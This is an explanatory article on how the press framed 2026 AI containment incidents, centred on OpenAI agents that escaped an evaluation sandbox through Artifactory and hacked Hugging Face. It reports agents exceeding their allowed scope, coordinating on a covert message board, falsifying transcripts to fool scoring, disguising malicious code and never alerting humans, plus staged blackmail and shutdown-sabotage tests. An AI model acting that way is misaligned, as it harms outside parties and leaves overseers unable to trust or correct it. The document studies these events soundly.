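# Media framing of AI containment incidents and company statements about dangerous models

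## What containment incidents and news frames are

A containment incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits that people set for a test or task, for example by reaching the internet or another organisation's computers. Several AI companies disclosed such incidents in 2026. In the best known, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The Associated Press (AP) story of 23 July, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), opens with an AI system that "breaks free of human control" and attacks another company on its own. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick instead blamed OpenAI, saying it had switched off its own protections, "misconfigured its own containment"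 and put an outsider at risk.

### How a cyber evaluation works

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A cyber evaluation usually tests an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The tools in OpenAI's set-up included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, according to its August 2026 technical report. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

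The test in the Hugging Face case was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". Some tasks may have no known solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the sandbox so that agents could fetch the software packages they needed. These came through Artifactory, a program that stands between the sandbox and the public package libraries. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory.

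Companies also switch off some of their usual protections for these tests. In OpenAI's public products, classifiers (programs that screen a model's activity) block high-risk hacking. With the classifiers running, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a classifier blocked it. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so it ran the test without classifiers and with the models' own refusals reduced, as it explained on the day it disclosed the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). This is a sensible way to measure skill, but it leaves little except the sandbox to contain an agent that has been instructed to attack. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found three conditions in every incident it reviewed: some classifiers were off, there was no live monitoring, and there was some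 route to the internet.

Words such as "escape" can mislead even when a sandbox fails. The agents reached other people's machines, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout.

### What a frame is

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of an event and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to readers. In Entman's account, writers use frames to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American coverage of the cold war, for example, treated a civil war abroad as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

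The AP story and Klonick's essay differ on all four.

| Function | "The machine broke free" | "The company lost control of a test" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system acts outside human control | A firm exposes an outsider to harm during its own test |
| Cause | The system "apparently decided on its own" | The firm switched off safeguards and built poor containment |
| Judgement | A "warning shot" | Ordinary firms cut corners |
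| Remedy | Stop making models smarter, probably by global agreement | Incident reports, independent audits, liability rules |

Klonick's argument depends on the last row. A law that requires companies to build a "kill switch" addresses a machine with too much power, but does little about a company that runs a dangerous test badly. Klonick's frame also leaves out the difference between having no barrier and having one that fails. The essay ends with someone leaving the door open, whereas OpenAI had stated a day earlier that the test environment gave no direct internet access and that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

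Entman argues that what a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasises, and illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when they were told that 200 would be saved, but by 22 percent when they were told that 400 would die, although the outcomes were identical.

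Including opposing facts in an article does not necessarily undo its frame. Entman distinguishes including scattered opposing facts from challenging the dominant frame, and the AP story is a fair example. It mentions the reduced guardrails and quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist, who said that investors read OpenAI's talk of danger as talk of power. These details support Klonick's account, but readers reach them only after the headline and opening have offered the other account. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

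Reporters draw these frames partly from existing disputes about AI and partly from news habits. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found a standing dispute over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a "digital mind", and people used frames partly to settle who was responsible for AI's effects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 2022 to 2024 across four regions. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers controlled for how negative the articles were overall. Some of the alarm in an AI story may therefore reflect the general negativity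 of news coverage.

### Claims about ability, tendency and responsibility

Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from treating different claims as one. A capability claim is about what a model can do, and a single success can establish it. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that OpenAI's models, with safeguards reduced, could break into a real company. How exceptional that ability was is a separate question. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that his firm's agents already produced similar results without the latest models.

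A propensity claim is a statement about what a model tends to do when it is able to. It needs a rate, and the rate depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside organisations' systems, about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. The difference doesn't show that the models were more reckless in AISI's tests, because AISI had given its agents open internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs probably had no way to reach outside systems.

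Claims about responsibility concern which people or organisations chose the task, controlled the safeguards, or should have foreseen the result. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made such a claim when it told Congress that the company had "established the objectives it was expected to pursue". The newsletter Platformer made a similar one when it wrote that "OpenAI lost control of its models". Measuring a model's skill cannot settle these claims. Great skill might even count against the company, because it gave the company more reason to build a strong sandbox.

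The word "rogue" suggests that an AI system could do something, was inclined to do it and did it against the wishes of the people who control it, which makes those people look like victims. This is anthropomorphic language, wording that gives an AI system human traits such as wanting, knowing or deciding. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli argues that reporters often borrow this language from the companies. In July 2026, an AP story described a system as deciding on its own. Navaroli quotes a warning that the AP gave journalists two months later, which said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

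### From the logs to the headline

Incident reports are based on logs of commands, times and network addresses. According to IST, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI could also read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces while it works. Logs show what happened and in what order, but not motives, and chain of thought may leave out part of what drives a model's actions.

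A company statement condenses what happened, and the company chooses what to keep. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares the victim's 23-page report with the seven points in OpenAI's update. A statement can leave out decisions by staff. OpenAI's statement of 21 July credits its security team with discovering the activity. The August technical report adds that on 27 June responders had already traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run, and that on-call staff had advised that the run did not need to stop. A statement can also characterise the models, as OpenAI did when it called them "hyperfocused".

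A wire service, which supplies stories to many outlets, then has to turn the statement into a few hundred words for the general public. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, that OpenAI "said" its agent "went rogue during a security test". The word "rogue" is a paraphrase that appears nowhere in OpenAI's statement, but the sentence attributes it to the company, and a reader would naturally take it as an admission. The story also leaves out the reduced refusals, which the statement mentions in its first full paragraph about the cause.

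The headline is shorter still, and each outlet can change it. A Pakistani newspaper ran nearly the same first sentence as Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), but its headline dropped both "OpenAI says" and "during testing". Headlines on the AP's stories became stronger within two days. The first was *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026), followed by The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). On 23 July, a headline included the claim that the models "broke free from human control". The first dated update on OpenAI's page came on 28 July, so new facts from the company probably had little to do with the change. Claims Journal instead chose *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), which leaves open whose mistake it was, though the story mentions the guardrails in its second paragraph.

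A company can also use a phrase that a critic has already used in the news. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, called the intrusion a "warning shot" in the AP's story. OpenAI used the same phrase for it five weeks later.

### Five questions for comparing incidents

Many details can be lost between the record of an incident and the news coverage of it, so useful comparisons start from the record. Five questions cover most of the differences between incidents.

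1. What did people tell the model to do? An agent with orders to attack software is in a different position from the one that OpenAI gave a spreadsheet task in May, which tried to break into Artifactory when it could not open the linked files. IST has asked what the evaluation prompts actually said, because the wording would help to separate a model's behaviour from badly specified limits.

2. Was there a working barrier? OpenAI's agents defeated one. In the Anthropic and Meta cases a misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests, had left the internet open, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. AISI had provided internet access on purpose. "Escaped" fits only OpenAI's case.

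3. Does the record show that the model recognised a limit? The evidence is usually a line of chain of thought, such as the one in which an OpenAI agent called its attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". What the prompt had said matters here too. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so its reasoning about whether a target was real started from a false premise.

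4. Did it conceal anything? Going unnoticed is not enough. OpenAI's agents left each other messages in Artifactory for weeks, which senior staff failed to grasp although an internal team had seen some of it. The agent in AISI's test that created a second account to vouch for its own malicious code is a much clearer case. A title like Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) asserts an answer that only the logs can support.

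5. Which people set up the test? It may be the developer, a contractor or a government body. Irregular had a part in cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a story that names only the model and its maker misses that connection.

### Incidents made public in 2026

The programmer Simon Willison has kept a running list of these cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), which had twenty entries by 10 October. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) also names the Chinese developer Moonshot, in an AI-generated summary that gives no details of Moonshot's case.

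| Made public | Incident | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview leaves a sandbox at a researcher's urging, then gains broad internet access | Claims Journal |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an AI agent; OpenAI identifies its own models as the source on 21 July | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI model leaves its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a public code site | IST |
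| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems | Willison |
| 4 August | AISI reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet | Willison |
| By 5 August | OpenAI reports that a model exploited a real website in a test by Irregular | Willison |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that its Muse Spark model hacked another company | Willison |
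| Early September | Researchers report OpenAI agents exchanging messages on public wikis | Willison |
| Mid-September | Researchers report a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software package library | Willison |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | Slashdot |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini hacked three companies in May | Willison |
| 6 October | OpenAI executive describes monitoring added since "the Medicare breach" | Willison |
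| By 7 October | Wikimedia Foundation confirms activity by OpenAI agents on its sites | Willison |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports agent activity on outside websites, including, according to press sources, 20 incomplete US visa applications | Willison |

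## The Hugging Face intrusion: record, company statement and coverage

### 16 July: an attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face published the first public account of the break-in, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. The company wrote that an intruder had got into part of its production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the keys and passwords that computer services use to identify themselves). It said an "autonomous AI agent system" had run the attack from end to end. Hugging Face guessed that the underlying model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run). It called the intruder "the attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement.

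This was a crime story in which somebody had used AI as a tool, and Hugging Face drew a lesson about defence from it. Commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advised other companies to have one ready. The refusals seem to be a real problem, but the advice also suited a company that hosts open-weight models.

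Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. His remark appears in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a story for the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI did not at first recognise its own models in the description. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its clean-up. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' involvement the next day.

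In its statement, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and said in the next sentence that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. A reader would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the technical report treats as a separate chain of events. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 10 August that OpenAI staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

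### The wording of OpenAI's statement

OpenAI titled its statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title mentions the two companies' cooperation but not that one of them had broken into the other.

In the account that follows, the models are the grammatical subject when the acts are harmful. They "identified and chained vulnerabilities", "inferred" that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and looked for secret information they could use to "cheat". OpenAI's staff are the subject when somebody measures, discovers, discloses or repairs something. "We" is also the subject of the decision to run without the usual classifiers, but OpenAI presents that decision as a way of estimating maximum ability. Later, in its list of repairs, OpenAI writes that the deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", without saying in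 that sentence who left them off.

OpenAI explained the models' behaviour in psychological terms. It wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and went to "extreme lengths" for "a rather narrow testing goal". "Hyperfocused" usually describes a person who concentrates so hard that they ignore everything else, so the word makes the attack look like excessive diligence. It also rules out malice, and nothing in the August reports suggests malice towards Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose the word a day after it had connected the two incidents, and the evidence it published later fits the word poorly. In August it published a line in which one agent observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Some agents had also put their own tasks at risk to help others.

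The statement is also a claim about what OpenAI's models can do. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and hoped its findings would help people judge what models could now do. It reproduced a chart from the UK AI Security Institute on which GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, does well. Near the end, it encouraged "other defenders" to apply for trusted access, a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence. Some critics saw the whole disclosure as advertising. Even if it wasn't, combining capability claims with an account of the failure affects how readers understand the failure. OpenAI gave as the "primary lesson" that safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities. This presents rapid progress as the cause of the trouble and a poorly monitored test as an example of safety work falling behind.

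The words "rogue" and "escape" do not appear in OpenAI's statement, in the updates it added on 28 and 29 July, or in the announcement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X. Altman's post, which the website traeai reproduced, began "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". This accepts responsibility more plainly than anything in the company's statement, because "we" is the subject and the models are "ours". OpenAI's long blog post of 26 August also avoids both words, although it warns of "loss of control". DW reported in its first line that OpenAI had said its models went rogue, but it quotes only Altman's post and the company's statement. Another employee may have used the words in an interview.

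On 21 July OpenAI named two models, the publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like its next product. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI explained that the second was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By then DW and other outlets had repeated the original phrase. After an investigation in August, the research organisation METR attributed about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

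### What the headlines did with it

Many early headlines began with "OpenAI says" but continued in words OpenAI had not used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Fox Business' *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* stayed close to the company's statement. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) added "secretly". Headlines from DW and the AP, whose story ran on ABC News, reported OpenAI as saying that its models were rogue. The Eastleigh Voice, a Kenyan outlet, went further with *OpenAI admits its AI models 'went rogue', hacked rival company*, where the quotation marks make the phrase look like OpenAI's own. A day after its first headline, Fortune made the claim without attribution in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Live Science's *No, OpenAI's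 models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* rejected the word.

The table codes the first sentence of each headline. The "actor" is whoever carries out the intrusion, since "OpenAI says" only identifies the speaker.

| Headline | Actor | Verb | Company named as cause? | Test mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 21 July | "one of its models" | caused | No, only as owner | No |
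| Fortune, 21 July | "its AI models" | secretly broke out, hacked | No, only as owner | Yes |
| Fox Business | "AI model" | hacked | No | Yes |
| Fatimah (DW), 22 July | "its AI model" | went rogue, hacked | No, only as owner | No |
| Fortune, 22 July | "OpenAI's models" | went rogue, hacked | No, only as owner | No |
| ABC News (AP), 23 July | "rogue AI models" | broke free | No | No |
| The Eastleigh Voice | "its AI models" | "went rogue", hacked | No, only as owner | Yes |
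| Live Science | "OpenAI's models" | didn't go "rogue", broke into | No, only as owner | No |

None of the eight headlines presents the company as the cause. Even Live Science's, which rebutted the "rogue" account, made the models the actors. Eight hand-picked headlines cannot show how common this framing was, and a headline has little room to mention a sandbox. Still, three mentioned the test, the detail that most changes the story, because people designed it.

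Writing "OpenAI says" is normally good practice. On 21 July the public had little except OpenAI's word for what had happened, and a careful editor would want readers to know that. But the attribution does harm when the words that follow are not OpenAI's.

The DW story shows how this can happen. Reuters had written in its own voice that the agent "escaped containment", got online and attacked Hugging Face to meet the goal of its test. DW, which credited Reuters, the AP and AFP, ran almost the same sentence but put "It said" in front, attributing Reuters' description to OpenAI. DW also quoted OpenAI's blog post as calling the test environment a "tightly controlled digital testing ground", a phrase that does not appear in the post as updated in July.

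Scientific American too cited OpenAI's blog post when it reported that an agent had gone rogue, and it wrote that the agent "ran amok". In a later article, it noted that headlines had used "rogue", a word that suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor: "Was this really running amok? No."

The press wording also entered the OECD's public database of AI incidents. The AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the event as a "malfunction" of the AI system. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who later counts incidents in the database will still find this one described as an escape caused by a malfunction.

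### The warnings that OpenAI missed

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter blog post, and METR published the results of its joint investigation with Redwood Research, another research group. According to these documents, the events began two months earlier than previously reported.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but others came across such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

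Responders had already identified the message board when on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it out of service. Investigators then found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Rebuilding the software also happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders of the response still did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet with a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

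OpenAI described its responsibility in two slightly different ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". The blog post's wording matters more to arguments over fault, because there OpenAI concedes that staff fell short of a standard, not only that a better outcome was possible.

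Training had also contributed. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward, which makes such behaviour more likely in this kind of training. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally taught some of the behaviour that headlines described as going rogue.

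OpenAI also had software that could read the agents' chain of thought and raise an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, knowing what to look for.

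Nearly all the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its key findings, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's response. A company has little reason to invent its own failures, so the dates and alerts that OpenAI admits to are probably right. OpenAI has said much less about why it missed the warnings. It has not explained why the team that noticed the board in May failed to raise the alarm, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such cases.

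### What METR saw, and how well it could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR staff and one Redwood researcher, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR stated that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

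The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that they had misled it. It took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls while they drafted and edited it.

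The counts are the best-supported part of METR's report. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To test its coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Many transcripts have gaps, so they record only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

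The models' apparent tendency to join the attack depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board. Agents with a solvable task had less reason to look for it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there. A headline writer could truthfully report that nearly all the agents joined the attack or that only a few percent did.

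METR also changed the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that the agents were after the test's solutions, and Fortune put "in order to cheat" in its headline. METR found that they could already cheat, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so submitting the calculated flag would have earned a pass. The agents instead spent days trying to get round the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

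Stealing the answers is at best half of the explanation for the agents' behavior. METR's assistants sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly aimed to understand or obtain the scoring program, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' work. METR had no time to check this sorting closely, and noted that the two aims were often hard to tell apart. In its August post, OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but confirmed that many agents carried on after they had the flag.

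### The five comparison questions

People had told the agents to attack software. According to METR, the instructions also named the one vulnerability each agent was to use and warned that any other approach would fail. This partly answers the Institute for Security and Technology, which had asked what the prompts said, but it does not cover the orders that agents gave one another. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reasoned that its task did not extend to Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though somebody with authority had approved. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may explain why the first agent treated the other's message as approval.

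OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated environment" accurately describes how the barrier was designed, but by 21 July it no longer matched what had happened in practice, because agents had already got out through Artifactory in May. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws in Artifactory but still used it to install software, so the next unknown flaw opened the same route.

The August evidence on whether the agents recognised a limit is much stronger than anything available in July. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task, based partly on Hugging Face's finding that the agent had not been trying to break things. But one agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added that its task was impossible, that its peers were doing it, and that it should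 continue. METR found no agent that had concluded the hack was part of the assignment. This finding comes from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it cannot show how many agents recognised the limit, but it is enough to refute Fortune's heading. It does not contradict Hugging Face's finding, since an agent can recognise that something is off limits without aiming to do damage.

Agents that recognized what was happening occasionally acted differently. One described the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. None told a human. Across the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and one of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

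The word "secretly" in Fortune's headline has some support, though the evidence came five weeks later and mostly concerns agents hiding from a scoring program rather than from people. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's set showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent managed to falsify part of the record, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR caught were small trials meant to fool the automatic scoring. Agents also tried to get past automated security checks. Evidence that they hid from people was rare. In the clearest case, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary diagnostics. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's honesty most when searching for such cases.

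OpenAI set up this test. Outside researchers had written ExploitGym and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's staff decided to run those tasks with reduced safeguards, let some agents use far more computation than its public products allow, left the monitors off and restarted the tests after the July outage. They did not choose Hugging Face as a target or ask for an attack on it. Both the models and the company played a large part in the incident, and the August reports showed that each part was larger than previously known.

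### The coverage in August

The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is about what OpenAI had noticed before the attack, which no headline in the table covers. The story reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, and explained how training had rewarded some of the behaviour. It also reported damage that OpenAI's July statement had left out: agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. But Axios worked from OpenAI's report, and did not mention METR's report or the agents that had written down that they were out of bounds.

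Fortune covered both reports the same day in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The rest of the headline advertises an account of what OpenAI still had not disclosed, so the company was under scrutiny here too. In July, most headlines that used the word "rogue" had attributed it to OpenAI. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI published the fullest account of its own errors, Fortune used "rogue AI attack" simply as the name of the event.

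## Other incidents compared with how they were reported

Alarming stories about disobedient AI models predate the Hugging Face intrusion. Two that spread widely in 2025 came from tests in which researchers invented the situation and the model could not affect anyone outside the test.

### Staged tests in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, abilities and risks. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Nobody had asked for blackmail, but Anthropic had written the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement.

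The Jerusalem Post later reported such behaviour in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios" and mentioned that the company was simulated. But the figure comes from a follow-up study in which Anthropic ran a single contrived blackmail scenario 100 times. The newspaper's wording suggests that the model resorted to blackmail in almost every scenario researchers tested.

The headline of Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* doesn't mention that the threats were made in a test. Anthropic shares the blame, since Gulf News quotes the company on "why Claude chose to blackmail", which could describe an event in a real office. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is more careful and calls the dilemmas fictional. Reporters can also make this clear, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) did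 when it wrote in the first sentence of a similar story that Claude had disobeyed Anthropic's chief executive "in a research scenario".

The staging also makes the result harder to interpret. In the follow-up study, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it wrote that it was being tested. According to the system card quoted by Willison (2025), a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised the test so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. Gulf News reported Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer behave this way. The old scenarios alone cannot establish that, because a model may behave well in them only when it recognises the test.

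In the same month, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran shutdown tests on OpenAI's o3 model. It gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The Independent's headline was "AI revolt: New ChatGPT model refuses to shut down when instructed". It left out both the test setting and the 93 runs in which o3 didn't interfere with the script. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told the model more clearly that shutting down took priority over the maths, the sabotage stopped. "Revolt" is therefore a poor description of what was probably, at least in this set-up, confusion about which instruction took priority.

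### Claude Mythos Preview and the email from the sandbox

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose to share with only a limited group of users. In one test of an earlier version, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few approved services, and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park at the time. It also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which Anthropic called "a concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

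The assignment therefore included the escape and the email but not the posts. The internet access is harder to classify, because Anthropic counted it among the model's "more concerning actions", but the model needed some kind of connection to send a message.

A retelling on the Chinese portal NetEase left out that Anthropic had told the model to get out. It said Anthropic's researchers were "expecting the AI to stay put" and said of the email, "No one told it to do this." *The Anthropic scam?*, a hostile Substack essay by theaicommons, instead stressed the instruction. Its subtitle referred to the episode only as a "Sandwich‑Time Email" and didn't mention the posts.

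Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported both the instruction to escape and what the model did unasked. However, it opens by saying the model went online "without authorisation" and mentions the instruction only in the next paragraph. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page had the best title, which said the model "Reportedly Posted Sandbox Exploit Details to Public Websites". Nobody had requested that posting, the only unrequested part of the incident, and the summary below the title begins with the instruction.

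Anthropic put two important qualifications in footnotes. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights, so the test did not show the model "fully escaping containment". Anthropic repeatedly called the model "reckless", but it used the word as loose shorthand for ignoring safety limits and generally did not mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

In the sandbox test, the model hid nothing and posted publicly about what it had done. Anthropic did find concealment in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions with earlier versions. In one case, the model edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the version history. Futurism reported both the posts and the concealment, and rightly treated them as separate episodes.

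### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), describes Claude models playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nobody had asked the models to escape containment. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

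Three models responded differently when they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems over about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had described such an upload on the real internet in its chain of thought as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars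 showed the year 2026.

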